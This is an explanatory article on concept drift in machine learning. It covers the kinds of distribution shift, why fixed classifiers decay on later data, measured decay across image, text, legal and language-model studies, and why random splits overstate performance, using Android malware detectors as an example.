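# How models trained on past data cope with concept drift, and why fixed classifiers get worse over time

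## The problem: learning from ordered data for a future not yet seen

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each case, and developers usually build one by fitting it to past cases whose labels they know. A bank can fit a classifier to its old loans and use it to predict which new applicants will default, based on their annual income, profession and marital status. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022) use this example in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* to show that as society changes, so does what those inputs indicate about a borrower. After several years of inflation, an income that used to indicate a safe borrower may indicate one who will struggle to repay, but the bank's classifier still applies the old rule. Researchers call such a change in the data *concept drift*. Their remedies include refitting the classifier on newer loans and using the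 differences between past classifiers to forecast what next year's should look like.

### What changes

Write X for the inputs, Y for the label and P_t(X,Y) for their joint distribution in period t, that is, how often each combination of inputs and label occurs in that month or year. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call this joint distribution the concept, and define concept drift between times t and u as P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y). The joint distribution factors in two ways:

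P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X) P_t(Y|X) = P_t(Y) P_t(X|Y)

In the first product, P_t(X) is the mix of applicants and P_t(Y|X) is the chance that an applicant with given characteristics defaults. In the second, P_t(Y) is the overall default rate and P_t(X|Y) is the mix of applicants among defaulters and among non-defaulters.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), as when the bank opens a branch near a university and its applicants get younger. *Label shift* is a change in P(Y), as when a recession doubles the share of borrowers who default. *Conditional shift* is a change in P(Y|X). In an example from Webb and colleagues, a new tax law changes which taxpayers count as compliant, even if the taxpayers do nothing different. Some authors also require the other factor to stay fixed, and Webb and colleagues suggest calling those cases "pure".

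Pure cases are probably rare, because the quantities depend on one another. For example, the label frequencies P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes. Webb and colleagues describe a company that makes products a and b in equal numbers, with a tenth of each defective. The company then improves product a, whose defect rate falls to 5%. The mix of products, P(X), stays the same, so there is no covariate shift, but the other three factors all change. P(Y|X) changes for product a, the overall defect rate P(Y) drops from 10% to 7.5%, and P(X|Y) changes because product a now accounts for a third of all defective items, down from half.

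The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, uses "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "data drift" for a change in P(X). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records that usage and another, in which an abrupt change is a "concept shift" and only a continuous one is a drift. "Prior probability shift" means a change in P(Y) in *Frouros* and a change in P(Y|X) in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) has a table of the competing terms. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" broadly for any change in the joint distribution, partly because the different kinds of shift tend to occur together and partly because more and more authors were already using it that way. From here on, "concept drift" has this broad sense,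 and the three narrower terms identify which part of the distribution changed.

### The shapes drift takes

Drift also differs in how it unfolds. In *sudden* drift one distribution replaces another almost at once, as in a stock market crash. In *gradual* drift the old and the new distribution coexist for a while, and a growing share of the data comes from the new one. Webb and colleagues illustrate this with engineers who replace a faulty sensor and switch back and forth between the old unit and the new one while they test it. If f_t is the share of the new distribution at time t, rising from 0 to 1, the data follow

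P_t = (1 − f_t) P_old + f_t P_new

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes *incremental* drift as a single concept that evolves continuously, so there are no two fixed states to mix. Inflation slowly changing what a given income means would be an example. In *recurring* drift, an earlier distribution comes back, as summer does.

Gradual and incremental drift can overlap. Webb and colleagues give card fraud during the introduction of chip cards as an example of incremental drift, since the new kinds of fraud grow steadily more common until every customer has a new card. The example could equally count as gradual drift, because during the changeover some customers have old cards and others have new ones. Webb and colleagues' formal definitions allow a drift to belong to both categories or to only one. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022)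 treats any list of drift types as a rough empirical guide, since one could in principle invent infinitely many types.

Webb and colleagues give two measures of drift that are more exact than the labels. The *magnitude* of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, using any chosen distance measure. The *path length* is the sum of all the small distances covered along the way. A seasonal pattern that returns to its starting point after a year has a long path but zero magnitude over that year, so comparing only this January with last January would not reveal the drift.

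Some types of drift are easier to anticipate than others. Of the types they define, Webb and colleagues regard only cycles with some fixed element, such as a constant period, as inherently predictable. It is fairly easy to foresee changes that follow the time of day, but not the onset, duration or size of a crash. Most forecasting methods target incremental drift, which Webb and colleagues do not list as inherently predictable.

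### The task

The data from one period make up a *temporal domain*. A developer has T of them, D_1 to D_T, collected at times t_1 < t_2 < … < t_T. Each D_i is a set of labelled examples from the distribution P_t(X,Y) at time t_i. The developer must choose the parameters θ of a classifier g(x; θ), meaning the numbers that training adjusts, so that the expected loss

E[ ℓ(g(X; θ), Y) ], with (X,Y) distributed as at time t_s,

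is small at some later time t_s > t_T. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The developer has no data from t_s, with or without labels. Researchers call this problem *temporal domain generalisation*, and the gap between t_T and t_s is the *horizon*.

*Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) takes the problem from ordinary commercial practice, in which organisations collect labelled data from daily operations, train a model on it every 48 hours or so, and use that model for the next 48 hours. Each model is therefore used only on data that comes after its training data. Nasery and colleagues train for that coming period, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate on past data. They limit the goal to the near future and say that generalising to all future data would require very different methods.

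The task differs from time-series forecasting because no single case has a history to continue. A meteorologist has yesterday's temperature at the same station, whereas the bank has different applicants each year. Only the distribution, or the sequence of classifiers the bank would have fitted to it, has a history.

Much of the work assumes evenly spaced periods and a target exactly one step ahead. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, call this the discrete version and contrast it with a continuous one, where the gaps between domains vary and the target can lie at any future time. Clinical records and social media posts arrive irregularly like this. A rule that turns each period's parameters into the next period's ignores the length of the gap, so it makes the same adjustment after a week as after a year. Yu and colleagues also point out that the periods are somewhat artificial.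 When a developer cuts a stream of data into months and treats each month as one fixed distribution, any drift within the month looks like noise.

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) study an even stricter version of the problem. The developer has the saved parameters from each past period but can't go back to the old data, because retraining a large model on its entire history costs too much.

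### Neighbouring problems

Three better-known problems resemble this one and differ in the data they allow.

| Problem | Labelled training data | Information from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Several domains, in no order | None |
| Domain adaptation | One or more domains | Inputs without labels |
| Online learning | A stream of examples | The true label after each prediction |
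| Temporal domain generalisation | Several domains, in order of time | None |

Ordinary domain generalisation covers cases such as training on handwritten digits and then reading house numbers in photographs, where the two datasets have no order in time. Temporal domain generalisation is the special case where the domains are ordered in time, and that order is the only extra information a developer gets. How much the order helps depends on the drift.

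Domain adaptation would suit a bank that already has this year's applications but does not yet know who will default. The bank can compare the new applicants with the old ones and adjust its model. A bank that must finalize its model in December for the following year cannot do this, because it has no applications from that year yet.

*Learning Time-varying Concepts* (Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, 1990) describes an online learning protocol in which an adversary picks the current concept, and the learner receives an unlabelled case, predicts its label, finds out the true label and updates its hypothesis before the next round. Researchers count the learner's mistakes over the whole run, so a few errors just after a change matter little if it recovers quickly. In temporal domain generalisation, they score the model only on the future period, and it has no chance to recover. One might not want to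 rely on feedback when it is slow to arrive, as with loans, where a borrower can take years to default.

### Three simple baselines

Before trying anything elaborate, a developer can ignore the question of how the data are changing and do one of three things.

*Pooled training* minimises the average loss over all the examples in D_1 to D_T at once, as if they came from a single distribution. Papers often label it "ERM", for empirical risk minimisation, or "Offline". *Last-domain training* uses only D_T. *Incremental fine-tuning* trains on D_1, then uses the resulting parameters to start training on D_2, and so on up to D_T. The final model is adjusted last to the newest data but retains something from the earlier periods. The "recent model" that Madaan and colleagues use as their baseline is trained this way, with each period starting from the previous period's parameters.

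Pooling uses the most data, while last-domain training uses only the most recent, and it is hard to predict whether amount or recency will matter more. Bai and colleagues report the error of all three methods on five classification tasks, taking most of the numbers from Nasery and colleagues. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Task (error in %) | Pooled | Last-domain | Incremental |
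|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating half-moons (synthetic) | 22.4 ± 4.6 | 14.9 ± 0.9 | 16.7 ± 3.4 |
| Rotating digits (synthetic) | 18.6 ± 4.0 | 17.2 ± 3.1 | 10.1 ± 0.8 |
| Popularity of online news | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 36.0 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.3 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 ± 3.1 | 25.8 ± 0.6 | 27.3 ± 4.2 |
| Shuttle | 0.77 ± 0.1 | 0.91 ± 0.18 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |

In the two synthetic tasks, Bai and colleagues rotate the data and use the angle to represent time. Pooling does worst on these tasks, as expected, because a single boundary fitted to points from every past angle is a compromise. On the three real classification tasks, pooling has the lowest average error, though on electricity and shuttle the results vary enough between runs that the ranking may not mean much. They attribute the news result to weak drift in that data set. The order reverses on the two regression tasks, house prices and the energy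 use of household appliances, where incremental fine-tuning has the smallest error and pooling the largest. A new method that beats one baseline may therefore have beaten only the one least suited to the data.

### Slow change and patterned change

A developer who uses last-domain training relies on the next period being much like the last one. Forecasting requires more, and Bai and colleagues state the requirement when they define their task: the distribution changes over time in some pattern, and that pattern has to continue into the target period.

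Suppose the best weight on income in the bank's classifier was 0.9 three years ago, 0.8 two years ago and 0.7 last year. A developer who assumes only that the weight changes slowly will use 0.7 again. One who expects the trend to continue will use 0.6, and will be right if it does. If the weight goes back to 0.8, the forecast of 0.6 will be off by 0.2, and last year's 0.7 by only 0.1. No amount of past data can settle which will happen. Madaan and colleagues make the general point that, without strong assumptions about how the data arise, the future can differ from the past in any way. Most research on concept drift has treated drift as unpredictable, as Yu and colleagues note, and has concentrated on detecting a change and then adapting to it.

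Early theory assumed only that change was limited. Kuh and colleagues extended the mathematics of learning to concepts that vary over time, such as a face that ages. They allowed only small or infrequent changes, because an adversary free to change the concept arbitrarily could easily make the learner's task impossible. Helmbold and Long (1994; first version 1991) also argued for a limit in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*. If at every step the true rule becomes, at random, either "always yes" or "always no", no algorithm can expect to be right more than half the time. They therefore required that each rule disagree with the next on only a small fraction of cases. Under that condition, it is enough to keep the most recent examples and pick the rule with the fewest errors on them, and they proved bounds on the speed of drift that this method can tolerate. Bartlett (1992),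 in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, dealt with the case in which the distribution of the examples changes slowly.

None of this early work tried to predict how the concept would change next. Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni came somewhat closer in *Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, which studied particular restrictions on how the concept could change, such as slow walks on a graph whose nodes are the possible rules. In *Learning Future Classifiers Without Additional Data*, Kumagai and Iwata (2016) fitted a time-series model to the movement of the decision boundary and used it to predict future classifiers. Their example was spam, where senders keep inventing new messages to get past the filters and fresh labelled data are expensive or impossible to collect. According to Nasery and colleagues, this line of work handled only logistic regression,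 a simple linear classifier, and its computations did not scale to neural networks with many layers.

Neural methods followed within a few years. Li and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that trained on sequences of domains, although Bai and colleagues object that it still treated the domains as unordered categories. In 2021 Nasery and colleagues introduced gradient interpolation, which makes the network's output a smooth function of time. Bai and colleagues presented DRAIN in 2022, a network that generates the parameters of the next period's classifier from those of earlier periods.

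## Why a fixed classifier gets worse on later data

Training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on past data. If period i supplies n_i examples, pooled training minimises

Σ_i n_i E_i[ ℓ(g(X; θ), Y) ]

where E_i is the average over that period's distribution. Each period counts in proportion to its number of examples. The future does not appear in the sum, so the result is the best compromise for the past.

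For a flexible model, the compromise has a simple form. At an input x, the model learns a weighted average of the past relationships:

P_pooled(Y|x) = Σ_i w_i(x) P_i(Y|x), with w_i(x) proportional to n_i P_i(x)

Suppose a bank had the same number of applicants with a certain income in each of three years, and 20% of the first year's applicants defaulted, 40% of the second year's and 60% of the third year's. A classifier trained on all three years together would estimate their risk at 40% and predict that they will repay, even though most of the third year's applicants defaulted.

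### How each type of shift causes errors

Under covariate shift alone, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the best prediction for each kind of applicant does too. A flexible model trained on enough applicants of every kind remains the best available classifier, but its error rate can still rise. Suppose it errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and no classifier could do better with the same inputs. If the self-employed grow from 10% of applicants to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, and retraining would not help.

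A rigid model can also get worse when the mix of inputs changes. A straight line fitted to a curved boundary follows the curve only where most of the training data lay, so it is wrong for later applicants who fall along a different stretch. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on checking credit-risk models, describes importance weighting as the standard remedy. This method weights each training example by how common its inputs are in the target data relative to the training data. It requires inputs from the target period, which a developer doing temporal domain generalisation does not have. It also does nothing for kinds of applicants absent from the training data.

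Label shift, when P(X|Y) stays the same, changes the odds of every case by the same factor. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [ P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0) ] × [ P(Y=1) / P(Y=0) ]

and only the last ratio changes. If the default rate goes from 10% to 20%, that ratio goes from 1/9 to 1/4, so everyone's odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. An applicant whose risk used to be 40% now has a risk of 60%, but the old classifier still predicts repayment. The extra errors are all among borderline applicants, and they all go in the same direction.

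*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) reports a large swing of this kind in tweets by US politicians. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true. A tweet whose wording favoured neither party would have been about 67% likely to be Republican in 2015 and about 33% likely in 2020.

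A change in P(Y|X) is harder for a fixed classifier to handle, because the classifier gives the same answer to the same input whatever the date. Suppose that the input fully determines the correct label, and that the correct rules in two periods give different labels in a fraction d of cases. In each of those cases, a fixed yes-or-no classifier is right in one period and wrong in the other. If the mix of inputs stays the same, its error rates in the two periods must therefore add up to at least d, regardless of the amount of training data or the size of the network.

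When labels are noisy, a small change in P(Y|X) can make a fixed classifier less accurate without changing the best label. If an applicant's risk of default rises from 10% to 20%, "will repay" is still the best prediction, but it is wrong twice as often. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk would also charge too little if its model still predicted 10%.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

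One can measure how much each kind of shift contributed once some labels from the later period are available. Let R_0(x) be the classifier's average loss on cases with input x in the old period, and R_1(x) the same in the new one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss into two terms:

E_1[R_1(X)] − E_0[R_0(X)] = ( E_1[R_0(X)] − E_0[R_0(X)] ) + E_1[ R_1(X) − R_0(X) ]

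The bracketed term is the effect of changing the mix of inputs while keeping the old relationship between inputs and labels, and the last term is the effect of then changing that relationship.

The difficulty is that nobody can measure R_0(x) for inputs that never occurred in the old period. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two relationships only on inputs that are reasonably common in both data sets. This gives them three terms, and they suggest a different repair for each:

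- Familiar but difficult inputs have become more common. Reweighting the old data may help.
- The same inputs now have different labels. The developer probably needs newly labelled data, or an additional input that accounts for the change.
- Inputs that were rare or absent in training have become common, and the model does badly on them. The developer should collect examples of these.

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether someone has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The nine-point loss could come from any of the three. The bank might add the price level as an input, because if inflation is what changed, the relationship between inflation-adjusted income and default may have held steady.

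### A boundary that turns

A small example shows how the simple baselines fail when P(Y|X) changes steadily. The inputs are points spread evenly around a circle, and the true boundary is a line through the centre that separates positive cases from negative ones. The line turns by 18 degrees each period. If a classifier's line is *a* degrees away from the true one, it misclassifies the points in two opposite wedges, each *a* degrees wide. The wedges take up 2*a* of the 360 degrees, so the error rate is *a*/180.

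The developer has data from five periods, with boundaries at 0, 18, 36, 54 and 72 degrees, and will use the classifier in a sixth, when the boundary is at 90 degrees. Training on the pooled data selects the line with the smallest average distance from the five past boundaries. That line is at their median, 36 degrees.

| Classifier | Its boundary | Average error on the five past periods | Error in the sixth period |
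|---|---|---|---|
| First period only | 0° | 20% | 50% |
| Pooled | 36° | 12% | 30% |
| Last period only | 72° | 20% | 10% |
| Correct extrapolation | 90° | 30% | 0% |

The pooled classifier has the lowest error on past data, and the extrapolated one has the highest. A developer who chose among the four by average score on that data would pick the pooled one, which gets 30% of the new cases wrong.

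A more flexible model would do no better than the pooled line, because at each point of the circle it would learn the label that was correct in most of the five periods, which gives the same boundary at 36 degrees. A longer history would increase the pooled error. With nine past periods, the middle boundary would be five steps behind the test period, and the error would be 50%.

The inputs in this example are always uniformly distributed, and half the cases are always positive, so a developer who monitored only P(X) and P(Y) would see no change while accuracy fell. Extrapolation does best only while the line keeps turning. If the line stopped at 72 degrees, the extrapolated classifier would misclassify 10% of cases, and the last-period classifier would misclassify none.

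### Measured decay in photographs, reviews and papers

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) measured decay on three collections of real, dated data. The first, Yearbook, has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the model predicts the student's sex. The second is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the model predicts the star rating from the text. The third has titles and abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2000 to 2025, which the model sorts into seven subjects.

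They grouped the portraits and papers by year and the reviews by half-year. For each period i, they trained a model on all the data up to and including i, then tested it on every period j. The scores M_ij form a matrix with one row per training cutoff and one column per test period. Cells on the diagonal (i = j) give the score on held-out data from the latest training period, and cells with j > i give scores on future periods. They define decay as the average diagonal score minus the average future score.

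On Yearbook they compared 21 models. Twelve were trained only on the portraits, in four families:

- multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which treat an image as a plain list of pixels;
- convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for small patterns anywhere in the image;
- ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers;
- vision transformers (ViTs), which relate patches of the image to one another.

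The other nine were "frozen encoders", networks that other researchers had pretrained on large image collections. Holzinger and Colletti left these unchanged and trained only a final linear layer. The table shows eight of the 21 models. The first column is the sum of each model's future score and decay, and the last is the decay divided by the model's initial lead over guessing, which would be right about half the time.

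| Model | Diagonal accuracy (%) | Future accuracy (%) | Decay (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| ResNet, large | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP, large | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt (frozen) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP (frozen) | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| MLP, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| ViT, large | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
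| DINOv3 (frozen) | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate architectures get worse fastest because they learn fine details specific to the training years. They show that the convolutional network relies on a small area around the eyes, while the MLP uses the whole frame, including the background. They call this evidence descriptive because they did not isolate the cues responsible.

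More accurate models may also decay more simply because they have further to fall. A model that starts at 66% can lose only 16 points before it does no better than guessing. The large CNN loses a smaller share of its lead over guessing than most of the other models do. It is also the most accurate of all 21 models on future years, so choosing the small MLP because it decays least would mean giving up almost 17 points of future accuracy.

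The averages also hide large differences between cutoffs. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost more than the CNNs (an average of 21.4 points against 16.7), the reverse of the overall pattern. For models trained up to 1978, average decay was negative in every family, meaning that they did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, apparently because the later ones were easier to classify. The 1905 results are close to useless because the accuracies come in steps of exactly ten points, which suggests that there were only a handful of test portraits.

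The Amazon reviews show a similar trade-off. Holzinger and Colletti measure each model's squared error, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors at first but the largest increases, up to 0.128. The error of DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language encoder, increased the least, by 0.043, from 0.806 to 0.849. A small transformer's error rose more, from 0.686 to 0.776, but was still lower than DeBERTa-v3's.

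On the arXiv papers, architecture made little difference. Most models started at about 97% or 98% on a measure of how well they rank papers within each subject, and lost around three points. Two of the frozen encoders lost more, including DeBERTa-v3, which lost 6.5 points. A pretrained encoder that is stable on one task may therefore not be stable on another.

### Language models trained on a single year

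A language model is also a kind of classifier, since it predicts the next word or word fragment. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) used three large collections of web text that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, then tested it on every year in that collection.

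Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they did not compare the raw losses. If L(s,t) is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, they report the excess loss

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The penalty is how much worse a model does on data from year t when it was trained on year s instead of year t. In all three collections, it was small for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It grew faster when the model was trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the other way round. Deployed models are always used in this harder direction, because the data they classify is newer than their training data.

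Thomas and colleagues also tested how well a model's past scores predict its next one, using 19 openly available models and 12 dated benchmarks. Using the most recent year's score instead of the average over all earlier years cut the prediction error by about a third. Scores do not always fall on later data. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored lower on later years when matching citations to scientific papers, but higher when answering questions about the news.

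### What else can look like drift

A score can fall because the later test data is harder, even if the model isn't stale. Later data can also be easier. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to find names in tweets. It scored about ten points higher on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2018, whichever earlier year it was trained on. An older kind of model gained only one to three points. Agarwal and Nenkova warn that Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so later tweets are longer and contain more names. A developer who tested on only one of these years could easily misread the trend.

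Some of the apparent change in the web comes from changes in how the data was collected. Thomas and colleagues saw their web text shift sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive that all three collections draw on, began to cover many more sites.

Memorisation can also make a model appear to decline. If a model saw the older test questions during training, its score will drop on questions published later, even if these are no harder and nothing else has changed. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of questions from the same scientific papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, most models did worse on papers published after their training cutoff. On questions that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, the drop disappeared, and average accuracy was about two points higher after the cutoff.

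The most useful control is a second model trained on the later period. Write M(s,t) for the score of a model trained in period s and tested in period t. The old model's fall from period 1 to period 3 then splits in two:

M(1,1) − M(1,3) = [ M(1,1) − M(3,3) ] + [ M(3,3) − M(1,3) ]

The first bracket measures how much harder the later period is, even for a model trained on it, and the second measures how much worse the old model does because it is out of date.

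*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports results for such a split. Ovcharov trained language models to predict whether Ukrainian courts had granted a claim in full, in part or not at all, using decisions from 2008–2013, 2014–2021 and 2022–2026. The models were two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual model, and two sizes of a version pretrained on legal text. Scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts each outcome equally. The last column is the second bracket above.

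| Model | Early model on early cases | Early model on latest cases | Latest model on latest cases | Total fall | Loss from being out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, base | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| XLM-R, large | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Legal, base | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal, large | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | 12.2 | 14.2 |

About a third of the base XLM-R model's fall comes from the later cases being harder. Ovcharov notes that the legal models fall less in total, though from a lower start. With the control, most of that advantage disappears, and the base legal model loses more from being out of date than the base XLM-R model does. The base legal model had learned the early period badly, and its early score varied by about eight points between runs. None of the four models is strong. A simple word-count classifier beat them all in every period,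 scoring 86.5 on the early cases and 69.3 on the latest.

Ovcharov also found that the XLM-R models trained on the latest decisions did very well on the early ones, slightly better than the models trained on those early decisions. He attributes this to the way law accumulates. Recent decisions cite old statutes as well as new ones, whereas no decision from 2010 mentions martial law. This could be one reason Thomas and colleagues found that text from after the training period was harder for models than text from before it, though web text may not accumulate in the same way.

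A fixed classifier can be out of date even when its score rises over time. Agarwal and Nenkova also trained RoBERTa to recognise negative product reviews, using reviews from 2001–2003. Its score rose from 69.9 on reviews from 2004–2006 to 73.9 on those from 2016–2018. But RoBERTa trained on reviews from 2013–2015 scored 78.9 on the 2016–2018 reviews, five points higher. Someone who tracked only the older model's score would have seen no reason to retrain it.

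How fast a classifier goes out of date depends heavily on the task. Luu and colleagues held the test period fixed and varied the training period. Over five years, the loss in F1 from using old training data ranged from one point for restaurant ratings to as much as 40 points for guessing a politician's party from a tweet.

Another control is to look at cases that did not change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on successive versions of three Python libraries. Accuracy stayed almost level for functions that were the same in every version but fell towards the newest versions for functions that had changed, so the newer versions as a whole were not harder.

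None of these comparisons can distinguish a change in the world from a change in labelling. Suppose the bank starts to count a loan as in default after 60 days without payment instead of 90. Borrowers behave as before, but P(Y|X) has changed, and a model trained on the new labels will beat the old one. The credit-risk framework mentioned earlier has the same limitation, because it tests for changes in the mix of applicants first and attributes whatever remains to concept drift. The bank would have to relabel some old loans under the new rule to find out which kind of change occurred. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict the new labels, but it matters for forecasting, because a one-off redefinition is not a trend that can be extrapolated.

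### Whether larger or pretrained models decay less

Pretraining usually helps a model maintain its performance on later data. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a network from scratch on 2014 tweets to find names, its score fell from 21.8 on tweets from 2015 to 10.1 on tweets from 2019. With pretrained GloVe word representations, the score fell only from 55.2 to 54.1. But pretraining did not prevent decay on every task. The pretrained model RoBERTa's score for sorting *New York Times* articles by section fell from 84.2 to 78.2 over the longest gap between training and test data, while a model trained on more recent articles reached 86.6.

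Part of the benefit of pretraining may come from text written after the classifier's training period. RoBERTa's pretraining text runs to about 2019, so a classifier that uses it and trains only on articles from the 1980s still benefits from text written decades later. The same is true of the arXiv results in *Drift Happens*, where every model trained "up to 2000" used an encoder pretrained much later. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this overlap explains their results, because GloVe was about as stable on tweets written after its training data ended, and RoBERTa decayed on news articles that its training data covered. They did not pretrain the same model on text from different periods, which would be a cleaner test.

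Larger models generally score higher at every date, but they tend to lose accuracy at about the same rate as smaller ones. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found a roughly linear yearly decline in T5 models, from the small version to one with 3 billion parameters. In tests by Cipollone and colleagues, Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters declined at almost the same rate from older to newer library versions. In Ovcharov's tests, though, the larger XLM-R model lost more than the smaller one.

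In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained language models on news up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019, alongside an up-to-date model whose training data included those two years. Enlarging the older model from 287 to 448 million parameters improved its predictions by 5.5%, but had no significant effect on how quickly it fell behind the up-to-date model. By the end of 2019, the up-to-date model with 287 million parameters predicted better than the older one with 448 million.

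## How performance on future data is measured

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the data, train on most of it and test on the rest. If the data covers several years, shuffling puts examples from every year into both parts, so the test set contains no examples from after the training period. In the earlier example of the turning boundary, a random split of the five past periods would give an error of about 12% for the pooled classifier, but its error in the sixth period is 30%.

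Shuffling can also leak answers. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular data set on bicycle hire, where the task is to predict how many bikes are in use at a given time from the date and the weather. After a random split, the training data includes times just before and just after each test case, so a model can do well by interpolating between them. It couldn't do this in real use, because the later time would not have happened yet.

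Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 data sets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tabular data, and found leaks in 11. Of those without leaks, 53 contain data collected over time and so may drift, but only 15 have the timestamps needed to split them by date.

A random split can also change which model looks best. Rubachev and colleagues compared four models on eight industry data sets, using random and time-ordered splits of the same sizes. In six of the eight, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a smaller advantage over neural networks on the time-ordered splits than on the random ones. They suggest that the trees may cope less well with drift or may have benefited from leaked information in the random splits, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

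### How random splits misled malware research

By 2018, researchers had published detectors for Android malware with F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, with *recall*, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

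Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training data, which makes the others easier to recognise, whereas a detector in real use has to classify families that did not exist when it was trained. Some of the drop in performance from cross-validation to the time-ordered test may also be due to less training data, since cross-validation trains on nine tenths of three years' apps and the time-ordered test trains on only one year's.

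Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call.
- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use. They settled on 10% for Android, where estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

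The third rule matters because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 60% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 60 malicious and 45 harmless apps, for a precision of 57% and an F1 of 0.59. If 900 are malicious, it flags 540 malicious and 5 harmless apps, and the same detector's precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.75. A correct time-ordered split does not remove this effect. In Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on such a split when 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware.

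To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, they score each one every month and compute its *area under time*:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} [ f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1}) ] / 2

Here f(x_k) is the score, such as F1, in the k-th test month, and N is the number of months. A detector with a perfect score in every month gets 1. Over 24 months, DREBIN got 0.58, MaMaDroid got 0.32, and a neural network that uses DREBIN's inputs got 0.64. MaMaDroid would have been the best of the three based on the scores in the original papers.

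The area under time is an average, so a detector whose F1 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 gets 0.6, the same as one that stays at 0.6 throughout. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months, so it might suit a company that retrains often.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* with Android data up to 2018 and case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where they found less drift than in the Android data. How much a random split distorts results therefore probably varies a good deal, even within security.

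### Fixed and rolling cut-off dates

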